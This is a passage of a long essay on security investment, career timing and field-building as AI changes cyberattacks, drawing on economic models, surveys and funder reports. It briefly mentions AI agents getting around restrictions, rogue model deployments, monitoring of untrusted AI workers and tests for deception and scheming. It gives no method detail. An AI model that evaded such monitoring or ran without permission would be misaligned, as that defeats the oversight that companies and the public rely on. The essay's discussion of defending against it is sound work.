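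The 37% figure has counterexamples, though it is often treated as a law. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson kept the original assumptions and built an example where the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. Loosening one technical assumption allowed examples close to 100%. Nobody knows the true shape of S for a real hospital, so the 37% figure is at most a reason to re-examine a budget that exceeds it.

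Some of the model's other assumptions matter more when deciding between spending now and later. The model has a single period, so it can't show when to spend. It also assumes that spending has no fixed costs and that the firm cares only about average losses, so it doesn't cover catastrophes that would destroy the firm. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou have applied the model to AI-driven attacks. They keep 37% as a general benchmark and advise updating the probabilities and losses as conditions change. Updating works for repairs a firm can adjust every quarter, but not for a building it has to start five years ahead.

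They also recommend counting losses that fall on customers and partners. If customers and partners would lose three times as much as the firm in the $400,000 case, the best amount to spend for everyone together rises from $100,000 to $300,000.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, but attackers may give up or try harder depending on what defenders do. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, modelled this for systems such as AI assistants. In a Stackelberg game one side moves first, and the other sees the move before choosing its own. Here the defender chooses how fast to find flaws (m) and how fast to end a break-in (μ). The attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker stays away if:

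m × μ ≥ (value of a break-in per day × flaws found per unit of effort) ÷ cost of a unit of effort

In their example, the right-hand side is 4, and the defender starts with m and μ both at 1. The attacker then finds the flaw first half the time, and the system spends an average of 0.5 time units under the attacker's control. Doubling either speed cuts the chance of a break-in to 29%. Doubling the speed of finding flaws cuts the average time under the attacker's control to 0.29, whereas doubling the speed of response cuts it to 0.15, because the remaining break-ins are also shorter. Doubling both raises the product to 4, equal to the right-hand side, so the attacker doesn't attack.

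This difference matters more when attacks are cheap. In one experiment, Majumdar and Chavan cut the attacker's costs to an eighth. Their best defender then put all its extra money into faster response. It was under attack for 0.30 time units, compared with 0.79 for a defender that could buy only better flaw-finding, and its total costs were 38% lower. Deterring the attacker completely would have cost more than it saved.

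The numbers are illustrative, so the percentages don't transfer to a real company. The result is still a useful challenge to anyone who plans to spend a whole repair budget on scanning. It depends on harm growing the longer a break-in lasts, as it does when an intruder gradually spreads through a network. Faster response does much less to protect an AI model or a set of patient records that a thief can copy in an afternoon.

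### Waiting for AI to do the work

If AI will soon do security work cheaply, paying people to do it today looks wasteful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the general argument that once AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled AI workers as it can afford, without having to recruit them. On this view, an organisation should save its money for later.

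A company should sometimes delay security work that is getting cheaper. Suppose a security review costs $60,000 today and the price halves every year. If leaving the system unreviewed costs $10,000 a year in expected losses, the total is $60,000 for a review now, $40,000 in one year, $35,000 in two years and $37,500 in three, so the company should wait two years. But if the expected losses are $40,000 a year, waiting even one year raises the total to $70,000, so the company should review the system now.

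Attackers get cheaper labour too. If the expected loss starts at $10,000 and doubles each year, the best date is one year away instead of two.

Some work won't become much faster with AI. AI can draft a plan in minutes for replacing a hospital's network, but ward staff still have to agree on a night when they can manage without it.

The reply I find missing from most versions of the waiting argument concerns preparation. 

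An organisation can use cheap AI labour only if it has automated tests, a list of its systems and a safe way to let an agent change those systems. If AI repairs become nearly free in January 2028 and a company then needs nine months to build its tests, the delay costs it $30,000 at the higher loss rate. Building the tests in 2027 avoids that loss, and the tests also help current staff.

A company can also save this year's money for 2028, but not this year's engineer-hours. So it may make sense to postpone an expensive contract while existing staff work on preparation. Cutting those staff would be riskier. *After the Buggy Whip*, from Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS, points out that higher-level programming languages were supposed to make programmers unnecessary but led to more programmers working on harder problems. AI could break that pattern by taking over the harder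 problems too, but if it doesn't, a company that has dismissed the people who understand its systems will struggle.

### How far a small website should go

LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, warned users in April 2026 not to treat it as secure. The warning came the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The site's small team, which usually puts speed ahead of security, told anyone who had ever sent a password or access key in a private message to replace it immediately. For the site itself, the team's approach matched the waiting argument. It had no immediate plans for changes and would consider a dedicated audit once the cost had fallen far enough.

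One user thought this too complacent, since nobody can reverse a leak and freely available models would soon catch up. The user proposed emailing everyone a copy of their old private messages and then deleting them from the site. A member of the team replied that people returning after two years would want to find their messages, and put the chance of someone publishing them all below 5%. Another user suggested a compromise of deleting the messages quickly if other platforms began to have such leaks.

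Deleting old messages can be worthwhile even if the chance of their publication is below 5%. Suppose keeping them online is worth $5 to the average user, and publication would cost that user $500. Deletion is then worthwhile if the chance of publication is above 1%. The two sides may have disagreed less about the danger than about what old messages are worth.

The LessWrong team was probably right not to rebuild the site, which would have taken many months of engineering for a target that holds little of interest to most criminals. Replacing passwords, as the team advised, took little effort and helped the same day. The team was also using AI to look for flaws in its code and had found some. Its decision to leave years of private messages online was weaker. Moving unclaimed copies to storage with no internet connection, as suggested in the discussion, would have kept most of their value and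 protected them even from flaws nobody had found. The compromise of waiting for leaks elsewhere takes even less effort, but it fails if LessWrong is among the first sites hit.

### How urgency sends effort to the wrong place

Engineers usually patch a server flagged as urgent before working on a rewrite due in 2029, because someone asks about the server every morning. Managers also have a reason to put the patch first, since they are more likely to lose their jobs over a known flaw than over a project that never started. One common mistake listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview about planning for AI, is choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the most impact.

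A company can protect slower work by assigning people to it who can't be reassigned without a senior manager's consent. In the example, this protection would cover 42 of the 100 units even when early attacks are 80% likely. Some structural work is quick. The security blog rud.is argues that hiding exposed systems behind a private network costs considerably less than discovering that detection was too slow.

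Deadlines create a different problem by encouraging managers to count whatever is easy to count. If a team has to close 500 flaws by June, it will start with the easy ones, and it gains nothing by removing the cause of twenty flaws at once. Majumdar and Chavan give a formula that shows how much this can slow progress. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks in 50 families of 20, and testers find one at random in each round, which may be one they have already blocked. If each repair blocks only the attack they found, blocking all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If each repair blocks the whole family, it takes about 225. Real repairs rarely cover a family so neatly, but a team judged by the number of flaws it closes has no incentive to attempt broader repairs.

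A reported failure may not be a real flaw, and a claimed repair may not work or may stop working after a later update. Better targets are how long the most important systems stay exposed and the share of new flaws that repeat an old mistake. A team can still cheat on these targets, but doing so is harder.

Repeated alarms wear people out. Staff who have given up three weekends to fix flaws that nobody exploited will be slower to give up a fourth, which may be the one that matters. Public warnings can have the same effect. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI once a widely quoted year passes without disaster, even if the forecasters had given disaster by then only a modest probability. Cotton-Barratt saw the same danger for unlikely early threats, because work on them will usually look wasted afterwards. Stating a probability and a date for reviewing it helps. Within a company,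 a fixed limit on emergencies, say four a year, makes managers choose which problems justify weekend work.

Emergency measures also tend to outlast the emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005. It renewed them repeatedly, and one that the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk did not lapse until 2020. Companies also keep emergency measures too long. An engineer who gets wide access to install an urgent patch may still have it two years later, and an intruder who takes over the account can use it. A company may renew an emergency scanning contract every year because nobody wants to be blamed for cancelling it if a breach follows.

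Expiry dates help only if renewal takes some effort. The system can remove an account's extra access after a week unless a manager approves it again. A manager who wants to keep a contract can show what the contracted work found in the past year that cheaper tools missed, and how much rebuilding the same money would have paid for.

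## Choosing a career when the time available is uncertain

Someone who wants to work on security can take a job now, train first, or work on long-term methods such as formal verification. This choice is harder to reverse than a company's budget, because a company can move money from rebuilding to repair next quarter, but a person can't get back a year spent retraining. The best choice depends on the length of the critical period, the time in which one more person's work can still make a large difference. The period might end because defenders catch up, because AI does the work more cheaply, or because a disaster that better security would have prevented has already happened.

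### From "train first" to "apply now"

Much of the published advice comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Its writers worry most about global catastrophes, so they tend to rank jobs securing AI models above jobs securing hospitals. Readers with other priorities can still use their advice on timing.

In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser encouraged people worried about global catastrophic risks (GCR) to consider working in security. Their employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, often in more prestigious jobs. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training in a top industry team, such as Google's, but advised people to switch to security only if they could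 accept the risk of not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years.

In 2022, Ladish and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, followed this up with an essay arguing that developing advanced AI safely would take an extraordinary security effort, and that security is hard to add later. Ladish considered it an untested hypothesis that any effort could keep out the most capable states. The essay gave a reason to start early, but they left career advice for a later post.

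Writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in January 2023, Bloomfield still advised beginners to spend their first few years in an organisation with mature security practices. Small organisations doing important work often have nobody free to teach beginners. Bloomfield also warned that some companies employ security staff mainly to satisfy auditors, so a job in the right field may achieve very little.

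The advice has since become more urgent. 80,000 Hours shifted its strategy towards very capable AI in 2025 and suggested that readers consider shortening the time before their work has an effect. Its current review, *AI security*, calls the field "unusually time-sensitive" and tells skilled people to apply for jobs right away. It suggests that beginners quickly become expert in one narrow subject, join a research fellowship or work at a leading research organisation. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that colleagues may have no security experience and that newcomers may get little feedback. An experienced engineer can cope with that, but a beginner who follows this advice could start sooner and learn less than under Bloomfield's plan.

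### Checking the 2019 forecast

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much worse.

The forecast's ten years end in 2029, and no good public count of these roles exists. But 80,000 Hours now lists 18 organisations where people can do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An average of two roles at each would make 36, and an average of five would make 90. The forecast of more than 25 has almost certainly come true, and demand has probably passed 75 as well, provided that security jobs at AI companies count. Some people advised against this career because they doubted there would be enough important roles, but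 that doubt now looks mistaken.

The "seller's market" that Zabel and Muehlhauser described is less secure. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that postings from January to September were 26.4% below the same months of 2025, according to the recruitment firm CyberSN. But 2025 was unusually strong, and the fall from 2024 was only about 4%. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, perhaps from a small base. Research was the only one of ten job categories to grow.

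A global figure for the cybersecurity "shortage" is little help in choosing a career. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, found published estimates ranging from 2.8 million to 4.8 million unfilled jobs. A person would learn more from twenty current adverts for the job they want.

### An engineer, a developer and a student

The table compares two paths for each of three people. The scores are invented, and 10 points represent what an experienced security engineer achieves in a year. Work counts only if it happens before the critical period ends.

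| Person and path | Period ends in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: security job now, 10 points a year | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Engineer: long-term methods, nothing for 4 years, then 25 a year | 0 | 25 | 150 |
| Developer: general technical job now, 4 a year | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Developer: a year of retraining, then 7 a year in security | 7 | 28 | 63 |
| Student: leaves for a junior job now, 2 a year | 4 | 10 | 20 |
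| Student: finishes a 4-year course, then 6 a year | 0 | 6 | 36 |

If the three end dates are equally likely, the engineer's two paths score almost the same, with 57 points for the job and 58 for long-term methods. The developer does clearly better by retraining (33 against 23), and the student does slightly better by finishing the course (14 against 11).

Each of them should take the quick path only if a two-year period is likely enough. Suppose they split the remaining probability evenly between five and ten years. The engineer should then take the job if the chance of a two-year period is above 38%. The student should leave only if it is above 60%, and the developer should skip retraining only if it is above 94%. The developer's choice is the easiest because they give up little by retraining for a year, even if time turns out to be short.

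Forecasts of AI progress span these thresholds. Ord's broad forecast gives only about a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within three years, which favours the slower path for all three people. But Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If that ended the critical period, the engineer should take the job now and the student would be undecided. The critical period might continue, though, because hospitals would still have old computers to replace in 2029. Ten years is no longer an extreme assumption either. Helen Toner, quoted by Forethought, observed that many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

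Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. He argued that a person's ability to help grows with experience, while the difference one person can make to AI shrinks as more people get involved. He advises aiming for the year when the two effects balance. Students should therefore usually plan for a somewhat longer period, while established people can concentrate on a short one because they have less left to gain from training. In Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he said there is still time to invest in one's position under all but the most extreme short forecasts.

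Todd suggested that someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times more than a new graduate. That figure describes someone who has reached an influential position, which most graduates never do, so it overstates the case for waiting. The table also leaves out Cotton-Barratt's point that a unit of work achieves more against an early threat. If work in the two-year case is worth three times as much, the student's paths tie at 14 points.

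### Skills that date and skills that last

80,000 Hours warns that work in AI security "won't always have a long shelf life". A monitoring program written for this year's models may be useless next year, but the person who wrote it will still know how AI agents get around restrictions, so a job that produces short-lived tools can still be good training.

Training that goes out of date is a worse problem. In the table, retraining raises the developer's contribution by 3 points a year. If that gain lasts, retraining puts the developer 8 points ahead after five years and 23 ahead after ten. If the developer spends the year learning a product whose usefulness halves annually, the lead is less than 2 points after five years and barely more after ten. A short course suits products like this. Four weeks of study means only about 0.3 points of lost work, which the developer may well make up within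 months.

Job adverts list both lasting skills and ones that may date quickly. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), written with other large technology and training companies, looked at security postings that involve AI agents. Python, a programming language from the early 1990s, appeared in 55% of them, and writing instructions for AI models appeared in 46%. The best way to write those instructions can change with each new model. The foundations the report lists include network protocols, operating systems, cryptography and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how).

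A survey of 856 security professionals by ISC2 (2026), a membership body, supports learning basic security skills. Only 26% thought AI had reduced the need for them, while 62% thought it hadn't. ISC2 sells certificates in these skills, so it has an interest in that result. But the respondents' experience helps explain their answer, as 89% said that AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisation. Someone has to notice these mistakes, which is hard for a person who knows only how to operate the tool.

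Still, a beginner with excellent foundations and no experience of AI agents may not get hired. When Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders what was hardest to find in entry-level candidates, 49% named hands-on experience with agents and 48% named technical depth. A beginner therefore needs some of each, and might sensibly spend most of the training year on networks and operating systems while using current AI tools for the exercises.

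### When AI takes over the beginner's job

Many security careers begin in an operations centre, where junior analysts review alarms, dismiss the false ones and pass on the rest. The work is repetitive, but it teaches people what an attack looks like. RSA Conference describes companies giving AI agents the routine parts of this work, such as reading logs and linking related alarms. According to SANS (2026), a security training company, 74% of teams are changing their size or structure because of AI, and reductions are most common among analysts.

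Kervin (2026), in *More cyber jobs, fewer ways in for new talent*, blamed bigger job descriptions and lean teams as well as AI for squeezing out junior roles. Cisco's figures for the G7 countries fit that account. In the six months to March 2026, postings with a senior title were up 65% on a year earlier, and those with a junior title were up 5.9%. But only 0.7% of all postings had a junior title and 6.7% a senior one, so we can infer little from these figures about the other 92.6%.

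Experienced staff are also at risk. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a survey by the security company Barracuda in which 56% of respondents had seen staff cuts linked to AI, split evenly between entry-level and higher roles. CyberSN also found 38.9% fewer adverts for chief information security officers. While 56% of ISC2's respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities. Entry-level jobs are evidently changing, but it's too early to say they're disappearing.

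The job that the student in the table expects to get may no longer exist in four years. If the student has only a 50% chance of finding it, and no useful alternative, finishing the course is worth 18 points over ten years, slightly less than leaving now. But leaving is also risky, because the junior job the student would take today may be the kind that AI replaces first.

A better response is to find another way to get the experience. Cisco describes a paid 12-month apprenticeship in Washington, with 15 weeks of training followed by nine months on working teams. Bloomfield notes that many security specialists started in IT support, and recommends hacking competitions and setting up a small web server to defend. Beginners can also investigate an alarm by hand before comparing their answer with an AI's. Using AI doesn't have to stop them from learning. Cisco cites a writing experiment in which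 people who practised with AI put in less effort but did better in later tests without it. The result may not apply to security, where a wrong answer can be harder to spot than a clumsy sentence.

### Experienced recruits and general technologists

80,000 Hours argues that a security specialist can learn enough about AI much more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. Getting used to thinking like an attacker takes years, and the review says employers can't wait that long. A commenter on the 2019 post, who had once tried to hire a security officer, had already suggested persuading established security specialists to care about catastrophic risks, as well as encouraging newcomers to train.

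This is convincing if the critical period is short. In the table, the engineer achieves 20 points in two years, and the retrained developer only 7. But experienced people can be hard to recruit, as Open Philanthropy discovered, and their habits may not suit the new job. In the discussion of Bloomfield's review, one commenter described contractors who wrote security policies for a company with altruistic aims. The contractors told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale, although sales weren't why it wanted security. An engineer moving into AI security will probably need time to learn what the organisation is trying to protect.

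The developer also has good reason not to retrain at all. Secure systems depend on people who can build and maintain them, and an organisation with a capable IT team and one security specialist may be safer than one with only a security team. In the PHP emergency, a security researcher found the attack, but the repair required people who knew the PHP engine. The table gives the developer 4 points a year for general technical work. For someone who already maintains a widely used program, the right figure could be 8, and a year of retraining for a job worth 7 would then be a mistake.

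### What hurrying costs

Many security teams have little energy to work harder during a short critical period. In *Life and Times of The Cybersecurity Professional VIII* (2026), a study by the professional association ISSA, 42% reported heavier workloads because of skills shortages, and 37% reported more burnout and staff leaving. In ISC2's survey, AI had reduced stress for 48% and increased it for 32%, and those with more stress were more likely to be spending extra time checking its output. Intelligent CISO reported a warning about "AI fry", in which tools meant to save time add to burnout because people keep switching between tasks.

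Suppose the engineer works harder and achieves 13 points a year instead of 10, but after two years has to take a year off, then returns at 10 points a year. If the period ends after two years, the total is 26 points instead of 20. If it lasts five years, the total is 46 instead of 50, and the year off is miserable. An exhausting pace makes sense only for someone who is fairly sure when the period will end, and forecasters don't have that confidence.

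Urgency can also push people into jobs that don't suit them. The forum post *Your goal isn't really to get a job* argues that many young applicants treat getting a role quickly as success in itself, which distorts their decisions. It recommends short projects to test whether they are good at the work. A developer could spend a few weekends looking for flaws in an open-source program before giving up a salary to do it full time. One reader of the 2019 post joined a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. A rotation inside the same company gives people real experience and usually lets them return to their old job.

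Abandoned training is harder to recover. A student who wants to act now should ask for a year's leave before deciding to drop out. In the table, a year in the junior job followed by the full course is worth 32 points if the period lasts ten years, compared with 36 for starting the course at once and 20 for never finishing it. Taking the leave lowers the total by 4 points but gives the student a year to see whether forecasts of a short period look right. Universities limit how long students can stay away, and a scholarship may lapse, so the student needs the terms in writing.

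People can usually reverse a change of employer, though it takes time and may hurt their pride. It is much harder to replace spent savings, or to return to a country after losing a visa tied to a job. Zabel and Muehlhauser pointed out that security skills would lead to a well-paid career even if the ideal job never appeared. That is still a real advantage, but it is less certain than it was: in a 2025 ISC2 survey of 16,029 professionals, 24% reported layoffs. A developer with a family to support may do better to retrain in the evenings over two years, or to resign only after getting a job offer.

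## Building a field under time pressure

A person choosing a career adds one worker to AI-era security, while a funder, university or government can add hundreds. Funders use the term field-building for work that increases the number, skill and organisation of people working on a problem. Some field-building tools help within weeks and others take years. The times below are rough estimates.

| Tool | First useful results | Usual obstacle |
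|---|---|---|
| Paying existing teams and open-source maintainers | Weeks to months | Few people know the code well enough to approve changes |
| Moving experienced people across | 3 to 12 months | Pay, vetting and unfamiliar goals |
| Short training | 6 to 18 months | Too few mentors |
| New organisations | 1 to 3 years | Founders, and customers for what they build |
| Degree programmes and research agendas | 3 years or more | Staff, and problems that change in the meantime |

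A funder worried mainly about 2027 should spend most of its money on the top two rows, but a university that wants graduates in 2031 has to design the course now.

### Paying people who already do the work

The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was getting roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). If each takes four hours, the work has grown from 36 hours a month to 280, or from a quarter of a full-time job to nearly two. Two people at $150,000 a year each would cost $300,000, which is very little for software that much of the internet depends on.

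Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reported a warning that AI coding tools create extra review work for maintainers while many projects lack reliable funding. After the PHP emergency, Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, argued that companies should contribute both money and people. Quintin described PHP as the work of a few volunteers, which leaves out the foundation's paid staff. The repair relied on those staff, which strengthens Quintin's argument.

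A group of technology companies has given $12.5 million through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and a related project, Alpha-Omega. That would pay about 80 people $150,000 each for a year. OpenSSF acknowledges that grants alone won't solve the problem. A volunteer with another career may not want a maintainer's job, and a newcomer needs months to learn the code.

Funders can also reduce the work that reaches maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried this with six projects. The AI tools produced thousands of findings, but the companies checked them and privately sent the maintainers only 99 reports. Paying for more scanning can add to maintainers' work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely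 unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

Poireault counted at least five new coalitions for securing open-source software, all announced within about two months. In July, the US government also launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. Some duplication is useful while nobody knows which approach works, but every coalition wants time from the same maintainers. The coalitions also have different aims. Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, concentrates on the software that Red Hat's business customers use. A charity could do more good by supporting projects that no paying customer has asked anyone to fix, and it should ask the maintainers what they need before starting another coalition.

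### The AI infrastructure security shortlist

Experienced people are scarcer than money in some parts of AI security. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* lists five problems that more experienced people should work on. Abbey Chaver, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote it as a personal view.

| Problem | Examples of the work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
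| Keeping models secret and free of tampering | Implementing SL5, checking training data for sabotage | 60–90 |
| Preventing misuse through authorisation | Checking who may use a model, stopping stolen models from running at scale | 2–10 |
| Verifying how people use computing power | Checking what a data centre is training or running | 20–30 |
| Using AI workers that nobody fully trusts | Permissions and monitoring for AI agents inside a company | 5–15 |
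| Preventing and stopping rogue deployments | Detecting a model that is running without permission, and planning the response | 1–5 |

Chaver started with three broad jobs: protecting AI from people, protecting computers from AI, and responding to AI's hacking abilities. For each kind of work within these jobs, Chaver listed the organisations involved and estimated how many people at each were contributing. Chaver favoured important problems that few people were working on, and left out work that relies heavily on machine-learning research. About 120 people had made significant contributions to the five problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time.

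The counts are rough, and Chaver called the investigation "relatively shallow". A low count also doesn't prove that one more person would achieve much, since few people may be working on a problem because nobody knows how to begin. Chaver put critical infrastructure among the better-resourced areas, with an estimated 150 to 200 contributors. That is many more than five, but still few for the number of hospitals and water companies that need help. The shortlist is therefore not a good reason for a funder whose main concern is ransomware to leave hospitals to others.

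Chaver also listed objections to the whole approach. A superintelligent AI might get past any defence, security might cost too much or fail because people are easy to persuade, and better security might help a few companies or governments concentrate power. Chaver called these views reasonable and answered them only in part, noting that security problems are better defined than those in much other AI safety research and that the defences depend less on how a particular model works.

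The scarcest people are engineers who know AI hardware and systems well, people who can write standards or persuade governments and companies to adopt them, and mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security. Chaver also wanted founders, because few technical organisations outside the AI companies turn policy proposals into working tools. The policy work itself has gone better. AI companies adopted RAND's security levels as a voluntary standard, and Nvidia developed a feature for verifying where its chips are after the think tank IAPS promoted the idea.

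Coefficient Giving offered grants to people changing careers and to projects or new organisations, and was interested in training security engineers in AI risk. Its call for projects, which Chaver recommended, closed on 25 January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* explained that the funder was moving staff towards finding gaps itself. By March it had another call open, which included projects that bring in new talent. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) passed this call on to the university's researchers.

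Its usual first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal once there was evidence of success. It discouraged new organisations with broad aims. Both practices suit a field under time pressure, because a small organisation with one task can start sooner and is easier to judge. A start-up may also find that today's customers don't want protection anywhere near SL5. A funder can pay for such work directly, by contracting for a prototype or by funding a non-profit that gives the result away.

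Universities can begin with a seminar before creating a degree. In a comment on one such seminar, Chaver invited other research universities to run it too and offered possible help with administrative costs. A seminar can start next term and show whether enough students and teachers are interested to justify a full programme.

### What 53 experts rated as promising

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which research on AI reliability and security a funder should support. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. The list had 105 research areas, and people rated only those they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5:

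- Importance: whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- Tractability: whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

| Area | Promise | Ratings of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 3 |
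| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 19.13 | 4 |

The exact order of the areas means little. The top area would have dropped to sixth place if one of the three people who gave it a 5 for importance had given it a 3. Two of the 15 areas published as most promising also scored below the survey's own minimum for tractability. The broader preference for practical testing and monitoring over theory is more believable because it appears across many areas.

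Several security areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Protecting model weights and encryption keys scored 4.50 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues thought such work probably needs larger, multi-year programmes because it combines hardware, ordinary software security and machine learning. A two-year, $10 million grant is enough to develop a good test for AI agents, but not to redesign a chip and get it into data centres.

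They advised funders to put sums below $10 million into testing and oversight over the first two years, and larger sums into coordinated security programmes over two to five years. The low scores mean that a small, short grant won't achieve much. For work that takes five years, that is a reason to make a larger commitment now, or to leave the work to a government that can make one, rather than to wait two years before starting.

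Only about one in ten invitees replied, and those who did may have favoured their own subjects. Of those who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science, so the survey may be a weaker guide to what security engineers consider feasible.

The answers also predate Mythos Preview by more than a year, so a funder should now pay for harder tests of hacking ability, especially ones with active defenders. AI can write much more of a research project's code than it could in early 2025, so $10 million buys more software.

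Chaver considered tests of hacking ability relatively well resourced, although the survey ranked them fifth. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how many people already worked on each area, and Chaver didn't estimate what another $10 million would achieve. Both sources consider it important to control what people and AI agents can access. After the Binance theft, in which hackers misused an internal AI tool, access control looks like a good choice for a funder with enough money and patience.

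### Two communities with different priorities

About five million people work in cybersecurity, so if one in a thousand moved to the shortlist problems, the number working on them would increase about fortyfold. Few have moved, partly because "AI security" means different things to different people. Many people who worry about advanced AI use it to mean stopping governments from stealing powerful models and keeping those models under human control. A company's security chief is more likely to think of ransomware, leaked customer data, failed audits and employees pasting secrets into a chatbot.

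The security chief is acting reasonably, because the company pays for protection against losses it would bear itself, and it would bear only a small share of the losses from a catastrophe that harms everyone. Many security staff have also spent a decade hearing salespeople call ordinary products revolutionary AI, so they find it easy to ignore another dramatic claim. Those who do become interested may find only research jobs that seem to require a different career.

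People who want to bring AI researchers and security staff together often propose better communication. AI researchers could speak at security conferences and describe risks in terms of attackers, access and damage. Practical courses could let security staff train a small model and attack it, which is more convincing than an argument about superintelligence. Regulation could also help, since a company that has to assess its AI systems will pay someone to learn how.

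In a 2025 talk with Nevo, *The AI Security Landscape*, Dan Lahav of the company Pattern Labs proposed a "broad tent" covering the security of AI, the use of AI in security, and building the field. A broad definition makes it easier to hold joint events and share methods, but it can hide disagreements about funding. For example, a budget for "AI security" could go entirely to chatbot audits and everyone could still call it a success.

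Offering security specialists well-defined jobs without asking them to change their beliefs may be more effective. An engineer who has spent ten years limiting what employees can access can do the same for AI agents, whether or not they expect those agents to turn against anyone. AI researchers still have to explain how a model might misbehave, because a defence designed only to stop outside thieves could miss it. A paid six-month project with one person from each field would probably teach both more than a conference.

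### Why governments can't hire quickly

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) studied how the US government could bring in outside specialists during an AI crisis and found that even the three most promising hiring routes routinely take three to six months. By comparison, the Cairn agents' campaign against East Asian universities lasted about 48 hours.

Each route has a further drawback. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Agencies can hire company staff as consultants, but consultants cannot do work that regular employees already do. "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so a specialist may have to accept a large pay cut.

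Security clearance adds more delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive material takes six months to more than a year. Non-citizens can't get either, which excludes many AI specialists working in the US. Past drug use can also disqualify people, and agencies judge it inconsistently.

Many specialists own shares or options in their employer, and federal employees are not allowed to work on matters that affect their own finances. This rule also covers temporary "special government employees", who serve up to 130 days a year and can keep their outside salary. An engineer with OpenAI shares might therefore need a waiver to help respond to an attack on OpenAI. Agencies also have too few recruiters who can tell a good AI security specialist from a poor one, and may compete for the same people if they don't coordinate.

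LawAI's most ambitious remedy is a national reserve of specialists who are vetted in advance and train together, with job protection like that of military reservists. A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost about $1 million, plus their training and pay. Agencies could also sign contracts in advance and then place orders under them within weeks, or at most a month or two, whereas choosing a new supplier can take up to two years. Listing the experts an agency already employs needs no new law and could be done within months.

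The reserve's main weakness is that a serious attack may also hit the reservists' employers. LawAI expects companies to resist lending staff when they need them most. A government could recruit more reservists from universities and non-profits, and agree in advance with companies on how many people they would release. The government would still need permanent specialists, because someone inside the agency has to judge the contractors' advice.

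### The costs of growing fast

Newcomers take up experienced people's time before they become useful. In a hypothetical team of ten, each person does 10 points of work a year. Each trainee takes 3 points of the team's time and contributes 1 in the first year, then contributes 6 in each later year.

| Trainees | Year 1 | Year 2 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
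| 20 | 60 | 220 | 280 |

Taking 20 trainees gives the best two-year total but cuts the first year's work by 40%, which could be disastrous if the worst attacks come that year. If only five of the 20 stay for a second year, the total falls to 190, less than with no trainees. Forty trainees would need 120 points of mentoring, more than the whole team can provide. A funder can ease the mentoring burden by paying experienced people, including retired ones, to teach, and by increasing the intake only after the first group has become useful.

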